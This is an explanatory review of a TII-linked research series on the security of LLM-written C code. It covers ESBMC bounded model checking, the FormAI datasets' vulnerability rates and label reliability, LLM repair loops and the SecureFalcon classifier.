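# The TII–Tihanyi–Ferrag research collaboration on LLM security and its influence

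## Who were the collaborators, and what verification method do they share?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text that writes prose or code in response to a prompt. Programmers now use LLMs to write software, and security researchers want to know how often that software is flawed and whether a machine can find and repair the flaws. Starting in 2023, a group of researchers around the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi, published four linked works on these questions. Three rely on formal verification, which uses mathematical logic to prove or disprove that a program has a stated property. The fourth tests LLMs on their knowledge of security.

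- 2023, ESBMC-AI: a system that passes a verification tool's error reports to an LLM, which then tries to repair the program. It comes from *A New Era in Software Security* (2023) by Tihanyi, Jain and colleagues.
- 2023, FormAI: 112,000 programs in the language C, all written by an LLM, with labels from the same tool for the flaws in each. The source is *The FormAI Dataset* (2023) by Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues.
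- 2023, SecureFalcon: a small language model that classifies C and C++ code as vulnerable or not, from *SecureFalcon* (2023) by Ferrag, Battah and colleagues.
- 2024, CyberMetric: a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, from *CyberMetric* (2024) by Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues.

Norbert Tihanyi, Mohamed Amine Ferrag and Ridhi Jain co-wrote FormAI, ESBMC-AI, SecureFalcon and CyberMetric. Lucas Cordeiro, the lead developer of the verification tool, co-wrote all but CyberMetric, which does not use it. Merouane Debbah co-wrote SecureFalcon and CyberMetric, Tamas Bisztray co-wrote FormAI and CyberMetric, and Vasileios Mavroeidis co-wrote only FormAI. "Collaboration" here means overlapping author lists. TII does not appear to have presented the papers as a programme. According to Khalifa University's *6G Research Center*, TII does have a formal research programme with the university, where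 Debbah works, but it is a chair in wireless communications that the two institutions set up in 2023.

Several of these people changed jobs while the series was coming out. Ferrag taught at Guelma University in Algeria from 2014 to 2022 and then became a lead researcher at TII, according to the ESEC/FSE conference profile *Mohamed Amine Ferrag*. The FormAI paper lists his address as TII, while SecureFalcon lists Guelma again. By November 2025 he was an associate professor at United Arab Emirates University, which announced his citation award in *CIT Faculty Member Selected as a Highly Cited Researcher 2025* (2025). Debbah was chief researcher at TII from 2021 to 2023 and has since been a professor at Khalifa University, also in Abu Dhabi. His work contributed to Falcon, TII's family of LLMs, according to Khalifa University's *Merouane Debbah*. SecureFalcon is a cut-down version of Falcon.

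Tihanyi is a former cryptanalyst who received his doctorate from Eötvös Loránd University (ELTE) in Budapest in 2019 and then worked in a hardware and cryptography laboratory in Abu Dhabi, according to Researchr's *Norbert Tihanyi*. His first papers in the series list TII as his only affiliation. *How secure is AI-generated Code* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2024), which presented the enlarged second edition of FormAI, also lists ELTE, where he is an assistant professor (ELTE's *Norbert Tihanyi, PhD*). Jain's listed affiliation is TII throughout, and Bisztray and Mavroeidis worked at the University of Oslo. Cordeiro is at the University of Manchester, and the later papers also list his affiliation with the Federal University of Amazonas in Brazil, where he had earlier founded a verification laboratory.

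### ESBMC and bounded model checking

The tool is ESBMC (Efficient SMT-based Context-Bounded Model Checker), which Cordeiro first developed as a doctoral researcher at the University of Southampton and which first appeared in 2009. Its history comes mostly from insiders. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) disclose in *ESBMC* that Cordeiro also co-founded VeriBee, which sells a product built on ESBMC's internals. Outside evidence comes from SV-COMP, an annual public contest for verification tools, where ESBMC placed fourth of 30 in 2024. Dantas and colleagues report that two rivals, CPAchecker and Ultimate Automizer, cover more of the contest's main category, but that ESBMC was the fastest there within a ten-second limit. The group said it chose ESBMC for this kind of speed because it had a very large number of small programs to check.

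ESBMC uses model checking, a family of methods that dates from the early 1980s. A model checker explores every state that a system can reach and tests each one against a stated property. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so checking them all soon becomes infeasible for real software. In 1999 Armin Biere, Alessandro Cimatti, Edmund Clarke and Yunshan Zhu proposed bounded model checking, which examines only executions up to a fixed length, the bound, and uses a general-purpose logic solver to search them.

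The FormAI paper illustrates the method with about the simplest interactive program there is. Tihanyi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, for a small C program that adds two numbers. Stripped to its core, the answer amounts to this:

```c
int a, b, sum;
scanf("%d", &a);   /* read the first number  */
scanf("%d", &b);   /* read the second number */
sum = a + b;
```

ESBMC first turns the source code into a control-flow graph. Each node is an assignment or a condition, and each edge leads to a node the program could run next. The graph of the adding program is a straight line. A loop would add a cycle, which ESBMC handles by copying the loop body as many times as the bound allows.

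It then rewrites the assignments so that each variable receives a value only once. For example, `x = x + 1` makes no sense as an equation, so it becomes x₂ = x₁ + 1. The result describes a state transition system. A state is the current position in the program and the values of all its variables, and a transition is a permitted step from one state to the next. Values that come from outside the program, such as the two numbers a user types, can be anything their type allows.

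The last step before solving is to write all this as one logical formula. For a bound of k it is

$$BMC(k) = I(s_1) \land \big[\, T(s_1, s_2) \land \dots \land T(s_{k-1}, s_k) \,\big] \land \big[\, \lnot\varphi(s_1) \lor \dots \lor \lnot\varphi(s_k) \,\big]$$

Here I(s₁) means that s₁ is a legitimate starting state. The middle part requires every step from one state to the next to obey the program. The last part requires at least one of the k states to violate the safety property φ. The whole formula therefore describes a real execution, no longer than the bound, that contains a bug.

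An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula about numbers, arrays and bits can be made true, then looks for values that fit the description. If it finds some, the formula is satisfiable and the bug exists. The values give a counterexample, which is a sequence of program states, with variable values, that leads to the violation. If no such values exist, the formula is unsatisfiable and no execution within the bound violates the property.

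For the adding program, the property is that the sum must fit in an `int`, which on common machines has 32 bits and a maximum of 2,147,483,647. The solver must therefore find two permissible integers whose sum does not fit, such as 2,147,483,647 and 1. A user who types them sees −2,147,483,648, because the result wraps round to the bottom of the range. Tihanyi and colleagues supply those two numbers themselves. Their excerpt from ESBMC's counterexample shows no input values. It names the line, the function `main` and the violated property, "arithmetic overflow on add", and ends with the verdict VERIFICATION FAILED.

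GPT-4 did no better with nearly the same request a year later. In the 2024 study by Tihanyi and colleagues, ESBMC reported the same overflow in GPT-4's program, along with two buffer overflows on `scanf`. (Here `%d` stores one integer in a variable made for one integer, so these are not textbook buffer overflows, in which text runs past the end of an array.) When asked to avoid security vulnerabilities, GPT-4 added only a check that the user had typed a number. The researchers also report that GPT-4 failed even when the prompt named integer overflow, but their evidence for this is weak. The condition they print as the failed attempt is the standard guard against signed overflow, and it works if it comes before the addition. The printed fragment omits the addition, so a reader cannot tell whether GPT-4 put the guard in the wrong place or the researchers misjudged it.

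To make their labels comparable with other collections, the group also mapped ESBMC's findings to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard numbered list of software weakness types. ESBMC does not output CWE numbers, so Tihanyi and colleagues assigned them by hand. The match is loose because one finding can correspond to several entries, and several kinds of finding can correspond to one entry. For example, overflows in addition and division look different in the source code but share the main number CWE-190. The dataset therefore keeps ESBMC's own, more detailed descriptions as its labels.

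### What the verdicts mean

ESBMC's results for a program fall into three classes. "Verification failed" means that it found a counterexample. "Verification successful" means that it completed its assigned search and found none. "Verification unknown" means that it could not reach a conclusion, usually because it ran out of time. The 2024 study adds a fourth class, "error", for programs that ESBMC could not parse or that caused another part of the system to fail.

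"Failed" is the strongest of these. The FormAI paper claims that counterexamples rule out false positives, or reports of flaws that are not there. In the later ESBMC-AI paper, Tihanyi and colleagues are more careful, describing the risk as very low and allowing for mistakes in the tool's implementation. The later claim is better because the proof concerns ESBMC's model of the C program and is only as good as that model. A violated property is also not necessarily a security hole. For example, nobody is likely to break into a computer through the adding program, whatever they type into it.

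A "successful" verdict can be misread as meaning that the program is simply safe, so the group records it in its FormAI files as "NOT VULNERABLE up to bound k". A program from the SecureFalcon paper shows why the bound matters. It has two nested loops, each running from 0 to 999,999, and adds the product of the two counters to a running total. The outer counter is zero during the first pass of the outer loop, so the program adds zero a million times. The total overflows its `int` only in the second pass. A checker that unrolls the inner loop a thousand times, or even half a million times, never gets that far and reports no violation, although the overflow is certain to happen. Ferrag and colleagues report that ESBMC needed more than seven hours for this program of about ten lines.

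A technique called k-induction can sometimes remove the bound. ESBMC first checks that the property holds for the first k steps. It then tries to prove that whenever the property has held for k steps in a row, it also holds for the next one. If both parts succeed, the property holds for executions of any length. The second part often fails for correct programs because it has to allow for states the program can never reach. A person or a tool must then supply extra facts about the loops. No method can settle every case, because whether a program is free of errors is undecidable in general.

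Even an unbounded proof rules out only the faults that ESBMC checks for, which are mostly low-level ones such as overflows, invalid pointers, memory leaks and division by zero. ESBMC cannot detect SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an input field, because it would need a mathematical model of how the database interprets text. The same goes for attacks that run through a web browser. A C program with a "successful" verdict may still use weak cryptography or pass an attacker's commands to the operating system.

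### The shared idea

ESBMC and LLMs have nearly opposite strengths. LLMs write and rewrite code fluently, but the models the group tested were unreliable at assessing it. In the ESBMC-AI paper, Tihanyi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a program that cubes 77, which makes 456,533, and then squares the result. The square is 208,422,380,089, about a hundred times too large for a 32-bit `int`. GPT-3.5 didn't identify the problem and, when asked directly about overflow, calculated a figure for the square and said it would fit. The researchers comment that the model had at least multiplied correctly, but its answer was about 176 million too high. Their mistake, if anything, supports their case for using a tool that does exact arithmetic. ESBMC flagged the line at once.

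Newer models made the opposite mistake. In *Vulnerability Detection*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2025) wrote a program whose running total comes close to the limit without crossing it. All the chat models they tried, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reported an overflow, while ESBMC proved in 0.73 seconds that there was none. This was one small program tested on models from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about later models. The researchers also built a case that their own tool handles poorly, a harmless loop that runs a billion times. An LLM can quickly recognize that the loop is safe. ESBMC took 46 seconds to check the first million iterations, and at that rate the whole loop would take about 12.7 hours.

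The model checker ESBMC is exact, but it is slow and narrow, which makes it hard to use while a programmer is typing. The group's three verification works therefore use it in other ways. FormAI runs it in advance on programs that an LLM has already written and uses its verdicts as labels for a dataset. ESBMC-AI puts it in a loop with an LLM, which uses the counterexample to locate and repair the fault, and a second check determines whether the repair is accepted. SecureFalcon uses the FormAI labels, together with several public collections of vulnerable code, to train a small model that answers almost instantly but provides no counterexample or proof. CyberMetric does not use ESBMC, because no model checker can determine whether an answer about a security standard is right, so human experts and other LLMs checked the answers instead.

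## How much AI-written C code did FormAI find vulnerable, and can its labels be trusted?

Before FormAI, the evidence that LLMs write insecure code came mostly from small samples. In one study that Tihanyi and colleagues cite, ChatGPT wrote 21 programs in five languages, and only five of the programs were secure at the first attempt. To estimate how often AI-written C code is vulnerable, the group needed far more programs and a way to label them without having a person read each one.

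### The 2023 dataset

The group generated the programs with GPT-3.5-turbo because it was widely used and GPT-4 cost up to 60 times as much. An LLM given the same request repeatedly tends to return the same few kinds of program, such as ones that add two numbers or manipulate a string. Tihanyi and colleagues therefore built each prompt from a fixed text with two blanks. The first blank took one of 200 program types, such as a QR code reader, a pixel art generator or a Wi-Fi signal analyser. The second took one of 100 styles, such as "relaxed", "mathematical" or "multi-threaded". This allows 20,000 combinations, so each was used 5.6 times on average to produce the 112,000 programs.

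In the fixed text, the group told the model to write at least 50 lines, be creative, not apologise and make sure that the program compiled. They did not mention security because they wanted to see what the model does by default. More than 90% of the programs compiled. The group discarded the rest, most of which lacked a header file. Collecting the programs took 24 hours on a 2017 laptop and cost about 200 US dollars. Nobody checked whether the programs matched their prompts. The group argued that this would be difficult, especially across so many programs, when the task is something like a board game "in an artistic style".

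ESBMC then examined each program for up to 30 seconds with an unwinding limit of one, so it followed each loop for a single pass. Tihanyi and colleagues chose these values after a trial on 1,000 programs, which they report in the conference version of the paper. With these settings, ESBMC flagged 519 of the 1,000 in about half an hour. Adding k-induction, the technique that can remove the unwinding limit, raised the count to 581 but took almost five times as long. With two unwindings, 100 seconds and k-induction, ESBMC flagged 603. Because the group chose the faster settings, its figure for the full dataset is lower than the one ESBMC could have produced.

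ESBMC found 197,800 flaws in 57,389 of FormAI's programs. The often-quoted 51.24% is the vulnerable share of all 112,000 programs, but ESBMC classified only 106,139 of them, because the compiler it relies on rejected some programs and ESBMC itself crashed on others. About 54% of the classified programs were vulnerable. The lower percentage in effect counts the 5,861 unclassified programs as clean.

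### Nine models in 2024

The second edition, FormAI-v2, addressed complaints that the first covered only one model and that its checking was shallow. Tihanyi and colleagues used the same prompt template with nine models and collected 331,000 programs that compiled. They then ran a tool that detects copied code and removed 20,469 near-duplicates, which left 310,531. Gemma-7B had the highest share of its programs removed, at almost 22%, compared with about 2% for GPT-3.5.

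To label the programs, the group removed the unwinding limit, turned on k-induction and allowed 500 seconds per program on a machine with 192 processors. ESBMC found 765,366 violations in 192,757 programs (62.07%). That is an average of 3.97 per flagged file, or about 2.5 across all files, though the paper gives 3.97 as the average for every file.

| Model | Programs | Failed | Successful | Unknown | Error |
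|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B (Google) | 36,787 | 67.01% | 11.62% | 16.30% | 5.07% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | 76,168 | 65.07% | 7.29% | 26.09% | 1.55% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 (Google) | 38,695 | 63.91% | 9.49% | 24.13% | 2.47% |
| Falcon2-11B (TII) | 11,946 | 63.16% | 10.28% | 24.56% | 2.00% |
| Mistral-7B (Mistral AI) | 9,934 | 62.08% | 8.36% | 25.88% | 3.68% |
| Falcon-180B (TII) | 68,463 | 62.07% | 6.48% | 28.67% | 2.78% |
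| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 38,921 | 57.14% | 4.23% | 36.77% | 1.86% |
| CodeLlama-13B (Meta) | 11,838 | 52.71% | 15.48% | 29.52% | 2.39% |
| Llama2-13B (Meta) | 17,779 | 51.30% | 12.36% | 31.78% | 4.56% |

Tihanyi and colleagues see only minor differences and no clear winner in these results. They are right that there is no winner, but the main reason is that ESBMC left so many programs undecided. GPT-4o-mini has one of the lower failure rates, but it also has the lowest share of successful verdicts, which the paper mistakenly ranks third. If every undecided program turned out to be faulty, its failure rate would be 96%, compared with 85% for CodeLlama and 88% for Gemma. The possible ranges overlap too much to rank the models from the table. Dropping the undecided programs would not solve this, because finding a bug is usually quicker than proving there is none, so the undecided programs probably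 include a disproportionate share of the sound ones.

The differences between models look minor by some measures, but not by flaws per thousand lines of code, where the paper gives 16.5 for GPT-4o-mini and 43.7 for Gemma-7B. Calculating the rates from the paper's own flaw counts and program lengths gives figures closer to 19 and 40, but Gemma's rate is still about twice as high.

The 2024 edition used much deeper checking than the earlier one and left out near-duplicates and all programs shorter than 50 lines. These changes must explain why GPT-3.5's rate rose from 51.24% to 65.07% between editions, since the model had not changed. The 2024 figure also combines nine models, so the overall rise from 51% to 62% should not be read as a sign that newer models write worse code.

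The 2024 study's main result, 62.07%, is also less certain than its two decimal places suggest, because the full run's results differ sharply from those of a trial run. To choose settings, the group again ran ESBMC on 1,000 randomly selected programs. With k-induction and 300 seconds each, 491 failed, 471 were successful and 25 were unknown. The full run allowed 500 seconds, which should have left fewer programs undecided, but the unknown share rose from 2.5% to 27% and the successful share fell from 47% to 8%. Chance cannot explain a gap that large in a random sample of 1,000. The final command turns on checks for overflows and memory leaks, and the trial may have left them off. Memory may also have run short, with 192 programs sharing one machine. The paper does not explain the gap. The figures it gives for the chosen settings, 519 vulnerable programs and 416 not vulnerable, appear to be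 left over from the earlier text, since they are identical to the 2023 paper's results for one unwinding and 30 seconds.

### Can a counterexample be wrong?

In its 2023 paper, the group claimed that counterexamples rule out false positives, but by 2024 it claimed only that the method minimises them. ESBMC's developers support the weaker claim, listing among the tool's limitations on its website that counterexamples "may be spurious if models are abstracted".

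C programs usually call library functions to read input, reserve memory or compare strings, so ESBMC needs models of those functions. According to *Operational Models*, a page of ESBMC's developer documentation, the tool comes with source files that stand in for library functions such as `strlen()`. If a stand-in permits behaviour that the real function never shows, the solver can find a valid solution to the formula that corresponds to no run of the actual program.

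Bugs in ESBMC, the tool used to label the programs, are another source of error. During the 2023 work the group found seven, some of which produced invalid equations for the solver. The 2024 study reports seventeen, including faults in the overflow checks and the k-induction code, and ESBMC's developers had fixed thirteen of them when the paper appeared. The group reported the bugs openly and fairly presents finding them as an unexpected use for the dataset. But the bugs also show that ESBMC was making mistakes while it labelled the programs, and the papers do not report how many labels were affected.

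The conference version of the first paper also says that the dataset has no false negatives. That follows by definition, because the labels cover only faults within the bound, but it is of little help to anyone who wants examples of safe code. In the group's own trial, 416 of the 1,000 programs passed verification under the chosen settings, and 349 passed when k-induction was switched on with nothing else changed. The 2024 paper acknowledges that the old setting could give "a false impression".

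The 2023 labels completely omit at least one dangerous practice, the use of `gets()`. This function reads a line of text with no limit on its length, which makes it one of the surest ways to cause a buffer overflow in C. ESBMC detected it but often attached the warning to a line in a library file instead of the generated program. The group left those reports out to avoid misleading models trained on the data.

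### The scanf labels

The most common label in the 2023 dataset, "buffer overflow on scanf", accounts for 88,049 of the 197,800 flaws (45%), so how to interpret the total depends heavily on what that label means.

`scanf` reads what a user types and stores it in the program's variables. With the format `%s`, it stores text, by default with no limit on length. If the programmer has reserved space for twenty characters and the user types fifty, the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. SonarSource's *"scanf()" and "fscanf()" format strings should specify a field width*, a rule in a commercial code checker, treats this as a vulnerability. Specifying a maximum width prevents it.

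The two overflows that ESBMC reported in GPT-4's adding program are different, because `%d` stores a single integer no matter how many digits the user types. The group has not always called this fault by the same name. In the 2023 conference paper, Tihanyi and colleagues call it an integer overflow in `scanf`.

Bachmann (2023), in *Removing undesirable undefined behavior from scanf()*, a proposal to the committee that maintains the C standard, explains that the behaviour is undefined if the number typed does not fit in the variable `scanf` stores it in. This means the standard places no requirement on what the program does next. Bachmann typed twenty-digit numbers into programs that used two common C libraries, glibc and musl. Both stored a wrong value, −1 or 0, and set an error code, with no sign of a write outside the variable. However, Sourceware's *Bug 13138* (2011) records a version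 of glibc in which `scanf` crashed on very long numbers, and one participant in the discussion remarked that the standard permitted the crash.

So ESBMC has found a real defect in the adding program but mislabelled it. Established guidance treats the defect as a number-conversion problem. CMU SEI's *INT05-C. Do not use input functions to convert character data*, part of a widely used set of secure-coding rules, advises programmers to read the input as text and convert it with a function that handles bad values. Qt's *CertC INT05*, which documents a checker for this rule, links it to CWE-192 (integer coercion error) and CWE-197 (numeric truncation error), whereas FormAI-v2 files the label under CWE-120, the classic buffer overflow. When a programmer asked about a similar warning from Fortify, another analysis tool, an answer in the online discussion *can fscanf buffer overflow when d is used*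 called it best characterised as a false positive and at minimum an inaccurate diagnosis. "Inaccurate diagnosis" fits FormAI's label better, since the input can trigger undefined behaviour.

ESBMC's stand-in for `scanf` presumably triggers the same warning whether the call reads a number or text. The published counts do not separate the two, so readers cannot tell from them how many of the 88,049 labels are misnamed. The programs and labels are public, so anyone could check. The most useful number would be the count of programs whose only flaw is a `scanf` call that reads a number. If that count is large, much of the 51% comes from a habit that is common in introductory C and rarely lets an attacker take over a computer.

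This also affects the comparison between models. The label makes up 43% of GPT-4o-mini's flaws but only 9% of Llama2-13B's. A model whose programs often ask the user for numbers will get more of these labels than one that writes its test values into the code, regardless of the quality of the rest of the code.

The most common label in the 2024 dataset is "Dereference failure: NULL pointer", which accounts for 289,548 flaws, or 38%, followed by `scanf` with 28%. An example in ESBMC's README shows how the NULL label can arise. A program allocates memory for 128 integers and uses it without checking that the allocation succeeded. ESBMC checks the case in which the allocation fails, the pointer is null and the program crashes at the next line. This is correct by the rules of C, and it matters on a small device with little memory, but on an ordinary computer a request for about 500 bytes almost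 never fails. If many of the NULL labels come from unchecked allocations like this one, they are real violations that few users would ever encounter.

### Toy programs, odd prompts and no human baseline

An attacker can exploit a flaw only if the flawed code handles something the attacker controls. Most FormAI programs are small, self-contained demonstrations that a user would run on their own machine, so an overflow would not let the user attack anyone else. The group acknowledges part of this, noting that ESBMC reports safety problems as well as security problems, whereas other collections focus on exploitable flaws. In response to the objection that the programs are trivial, the group argues that developers ask LLMs for small pieces like these and then build them into larger projects. That is a good reason to care about the flaws LLMs tend to produce, but it does not justify assuming that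 every flagged file is exploitable, as the word "vulnerable" suggests.

The prompts are also unusual, since few developers ask for file handling in a "romantic" style or tell a model to be creative and never say sorry. Tihanyi and colleagues say the styles add variety, and report that "romantic" and "happy" versions of a task produce different programs. Only about 6% of the programs are near-duplicates, which supports this. But varied programs are not necessarily realistic, and the instruction to write at least 50 lines gives each program more room for mistakes. The 2024 paper leaves open how tasks and styles affect the flaws, and whether the successful programs reflect good practice or merely take no user input. Both questions would have to be answered before the vulnerability rates could be applied to everyday coding.

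The most serious gap is that neither edition runs ESBMC with the same settings on a matching set of small programs written by people. Human programmers also read numbers with `scanf` and forget to check whether a memory request succeeded, and the models learned from their code. Without a human baseline, readers cannot conclude from the 62% figure that an LLM is worse than a student or a professional. The group instead compares how often C keywords such as `if` and `return` appear in its programs and in BigVul, a collection of functions from real projects, and finds similar frequencies. This suggests that the generated code looks like C as people write it, but keyword frequencies are almost no help in estimating how many errors either kind contains. BigVul could not serve as a full baseline because its functions lack the surrounding code they need to compile.

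User studies address the question more directly, and the two that the 2023 paper summarises had different results. A Stanford study found that programmers with an AI assistant were at higher risk of introducing security flaws. The other study, of 50 students working on one task, found that those with an assistant introduced flaws at the same rate as those without.

These percentages can't be applied to current coding agents, which compile, test and revise their code. The newest model in the table, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024, and each model answered a single prompt with no chance to do any of these. The prompt template and the ESBMC commands are public, so the experiment is easy to repeat with newer models. A rerun would be more useful if it included human-written programs and separated the `scanf` calls that read numbers from those that read text.

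## Does a model checker help language models to repair and detect bugs?

The group built ESBMC-AI because ESBMC cannot fix the faults it finds, and SecureFalcon because ESBMC can take hours over some loops.

### The repair loop

A user gives ESBMC-AI a C program, and ESBMC checks it. If the check fails, ESBMC-AI prompts an LLM with the source code and the counterexample, which includes the line number and the violated property. The LLM returns a new version of the program, which ESBMC also checks. The process repeats if that check fails.

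Experts in the group wrote a separate prompt template for each kind of flaw, because a null pointer needs different advice from an unbounded `scanf`. Tihanyi and colleagues say that a general request to fix the code would work much worse, but they give no figures. ESBMC-AI also has a chat mode, in which the LLM explains the fault and the programmer edits the code.

Their demonstration uses a program that cubes 77 and squares the result, in which the unaided model found no overflow. ESBMC reported an overflow in the line that squares the cube. Given that message, the model explained the limits of an `int` and stored both the cube and its square as `long long int`, which has enough room for them. ESBMC accepted the new version. Versions of the paper differ on which model this was. The first, from May 2023, attributes the mistaken answers to GPT-4, while the one presented at the AST conference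 in 2025 attributes almost the same words to GPT-3.5.

### How often the repairs worked

In 2023 the group tried the loop with GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 programs of 20 to 50 lines and reported success rates of up to 80%. For the 2025 version they used GPT-4o and 50,000 FormAI programs. ESBMC found flaws in 31,801 of these when it ran with no limit on loops and up to 500 seconds per program. The repair rates, however, come from a much smaller set of 1,337 repairs, which the group checked by hand, with at least three experts looking at each patch. The results after one attempt were:

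| Type of flaw | Repairs | Passed | Failed | Undecided | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array bounds, lower | 182 | 174 | 4 | 4 | 95.60% |
| Buffer overflow on `fscanf` | 241 | 220 | 13 | 8 | 91.29% |
| Buffer overflow on `scanf` | 175 | 160 | 8 | 7 | 90.40% |
| Division by zero | 133 | 115 | 8 | 10 | 86.47% |
| NULL pointer | 229 | 184 | 40 | 5 | 80.35% |
| Overflow in addition | 73 | 52 | 16 | 5 | 70.27% |
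| Forgotten memory | 187 | 91 | 83 | 13 | 48.66% |
| Array bounds, upper | 117 | 48 | 65 | 4 | 41.03% |

Two of the percentages do not match their counts, since 160 of 175 is 91.43% and 52 of 73 is 71.23%. In total, 1,044 repairs (78%) passed. Weighting the eight types by how often they occur in the 50,000 programs gives almost the same figure, 77%. But these types cover only about 70% of the flaws ESBMC found. For example, the group did not report repair rates for invalid pointers, which are more common than five of the types in the table.

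Lower-bound array errors are repaired much more often than upper-bound ones because they usually need only an extra check. In a typical lower-bound error, a program reads a line of text and erases the character at position length − 1. If the line is empty, that position is −1, and an `if` statement fixes the error. To repair an upper-bound error, the model has to work out how large the array must be, and it often just added one. In the group's example, ESBMC first reported that the number of received bytes might not be below 80. After the repair, it reported the same error with 81.

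In ESBMC, "forgotten memory" means memory that a program never releases. When the model repaired one line, the fault often reappeared on another, and the trace sometimes led into library functions whose code was missing from the prompt. Repairing the addition in an expression such as (A + B) × 1000 can expose an overflow in the multiplication. A second round raised the success rate for additions to 88%.

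### What a passed check is worth

During repair, ESBMC follows each loop in a program only once and stops after ten seconds, so that a programmer working in an editor does not wait long. The re-check can therefore miss a fault that appears on the second pass through a loop. FormAI's 2023 trial shows this risk, since fewer programs passed once the group switched on k-induction.

*The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a study of C++ programs written by people and by AI, provides more direct evidence. It compared ESBMC with sanitizers, which check for memory and arithmetic faults while a program runs. The sanitizers flagged 657 programs, and ESBMC missed 537 of them. It ran out of time on 290, failed to parse 145, stopped with an error on 3 and passed the other 99. ESBMC also flagged 1,160 programs that the sanitizers did not, which is less surprising because sanitizers detect only the faults that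 the test inputs trigger.

Even a perfect checker for overflows and bad pointers would accept a patch that deleted the faulty feature. The human review was meant to catch such patches. For `scanf`, Tihanyi and colleagues report that all 160 patches ESBMC accepted were correct and left the program's behaviour unchanged. But for every type of flaw, the number of successes equals the number of patches that ESBMC passed. Either the experts rejected none of the 1,044, or the table does not include their rejections. It is also not easy to judge whether a patch changes behaviour. The printed repair for the array error does change it, probably for the better. The original always erased the last character of the line, but the new version erases it only if it is a line break.

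In their 2025 overview of vulnerability detection, the group claim more than these results support. They write that further prompting eventually resolved the remaining bugs, and that formal analysis guarantees that a fix is correct. The ESBMC-AI paper gives second-round results only for additions, where 12% of the repairs still failed.

The overview also describes systems that divide the work differently. In Lemur, an LLM suggests properties a program might have, such as a condition that always holds in a loop, and a solver tests each suggestion before using it in a proof. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot damage the program, because the LLM never edits the code. PropertyGPT uses GPT-4 to write formal properties for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. It recovered 80% of the properties in a reference set and helped find 12 previously unknown flaws that earned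 bug bounties.

### How much of the gain comes from the checker?

Tihanyi and colleagues report that LLMs repair about 31–37% of flaws without ESBMC's output and 80–90% with it. This comparison is the main evidence that the checker helps, but the paper gives no sample size, prompt or breakdown by type of flaw for the runs without ESBMC. The 80–90% range also exceeds the 78% in the paper's table, so it probably describes easier types of flaw.

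ESBMC's output very plausibly helps a model repair bugs, since a model that knows the line and the fault has less to work out. But the group also uses ESBMC to judge the repairs, which favors a model that has seen its error report. An unaided model might fix a different, real bug and get no credit. To measure what the counterexample adds, the group would need a third condition in which the model gets only the line number and the name of the fault. A tool that needs less computation could often supply those.

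One of the paper's examples contains a function called `MD5`, the name of an outdated cryptographic method, but the function only does arithmetic that overflows. An unaided model complained about weak cryptography and a password in the code, and it missed the overflow even after ten attempts. The researchers rightly reject the complaint about cryptography. But they also say that the code contains no embedded password, although the printed program defines a string called `password` with the value "Secret!". The program never uses the string, but a reviewer could reasonably mention it.

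### SecureFalcon

The group built SecureFalcon for cases like the nested loop that took ESBMC more than seven hours. It has 121 million parameters, while the Falcon model it derives from has 40 billion. Its final layer produces one score for "vulnerable" and one for "not vulnerable", and the higher score determines the label. Another version produces twelve scores and also identifies the type of flaw. Neither version shows which line is faulty or provides an input that triggers the fault.

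Ferrag and colleagues report that SecureFalcon reached 94% accuracy on a test set from FormAI. Always answering "vulnerable" would score 77%, because 15,533 of the 20,061 test samples have that label. SecureFalcon missed 483 of the vulnerable samples and wrongly flagged 740 of the 4,528 clean ones, or about 16%.

A random forest, an older method that takes a vote among many decision trees, reached 91% on the same task. Ferrag and colleagues themselves suggest that simple surface features, such as keywords, may be enough to recognise FormAI's flaws. The most common flaw in their processed data is the `scanf` overflow, with 29,843 samples, and the word `scanf` alone would be a strong clue. Their experiments on parts of the model point the same way. Accuracy fell to 89% without the special tokens for C keywords, punctuation and library functions, but only to 91% without the information about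 word order. (Models of this kind can recover some of the order by other means.)

SecureFalcon has a much larger lead in identifying the type of flaw, with 92% accuracy against 77% for the random forest. However, CodeBERT, a language model of similar size, reached only 71%, and the paper does not explain the 21-point gap.

### Did the test programs also appear in training?

The tables in Ferrag and colleagues' paper suggest that many programs appear more than once in the training and test data. The paper starts with 197,800 vulnerable samples, which is the number of flaws in FormAI, so a program with three flaws seems to appear three times. Nine tenths of the samples went into the training set and one tenth into the test set. After processing, 55,374 vulnerable samples remained for training and 15,533 for testing. The total, 70,907, is more than the 57,389 distinct vulnerable programs in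 FormAI.

If each sample is a whole program and the group removed duplicates within each set separately, at least 13,518 of the 15,533 vulnerable test samples (87%) were also in the training set. This is an inference, because the paper does not report any overlap. The average sample has 272 words, which is consistent with a whole program of the length the group requested. The size of the test set is also consistent with both assumptions. With an average of 3.4 copies of each program, a random tenth of the samples would include at most about 30% of the programs, and 15,533 is 27% of them.

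An overlap this large would let SecureFalcon recognise vulnerable programs it had already seen, and the random forest would have the same advantage. The clean programs should have only one copy each, so the false-alarm rate of 16% is probably the best guide to how SecureFalcon treats new code. The group could settle this by splitting FormAI by program and repeating the test.

### Results on code from other collections

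A model cannot learn from FormAI's labels to recognize flaws that ESBMC does not detect, such as command injection. The group therefore combined six public collections into FalconVulnDB, which contains about 767,000 samples after processing. Most come from open-source projects, and their labels do not depend on ESBMC.

SecureFalcon reached 92% accuracy here, but always answering "not vulnerable" would score 81%. Its macro-F1 was only 0.74. An F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of real flaws that the model finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so rare flaws count as much as common ones. SecureFalcon's F1 was 0.26 for out-of-bounds writes, which rank second on the 2024 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses.

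SecureFalcon may do better on some bug types because their samples come largely from Juliet, a collection of artificial test cases built from templates, which are much easier to learn than flaws in real projects. This may explain the results better than Ferrag and colleagues' suggestion that the model had too few examples of its weakest types. SecureFalcon scored a perfect 1.00 on mismatched memory routines, which have 414 samples in the test set, fewer than the 524 for out-of-bounds writes, where it did worse.

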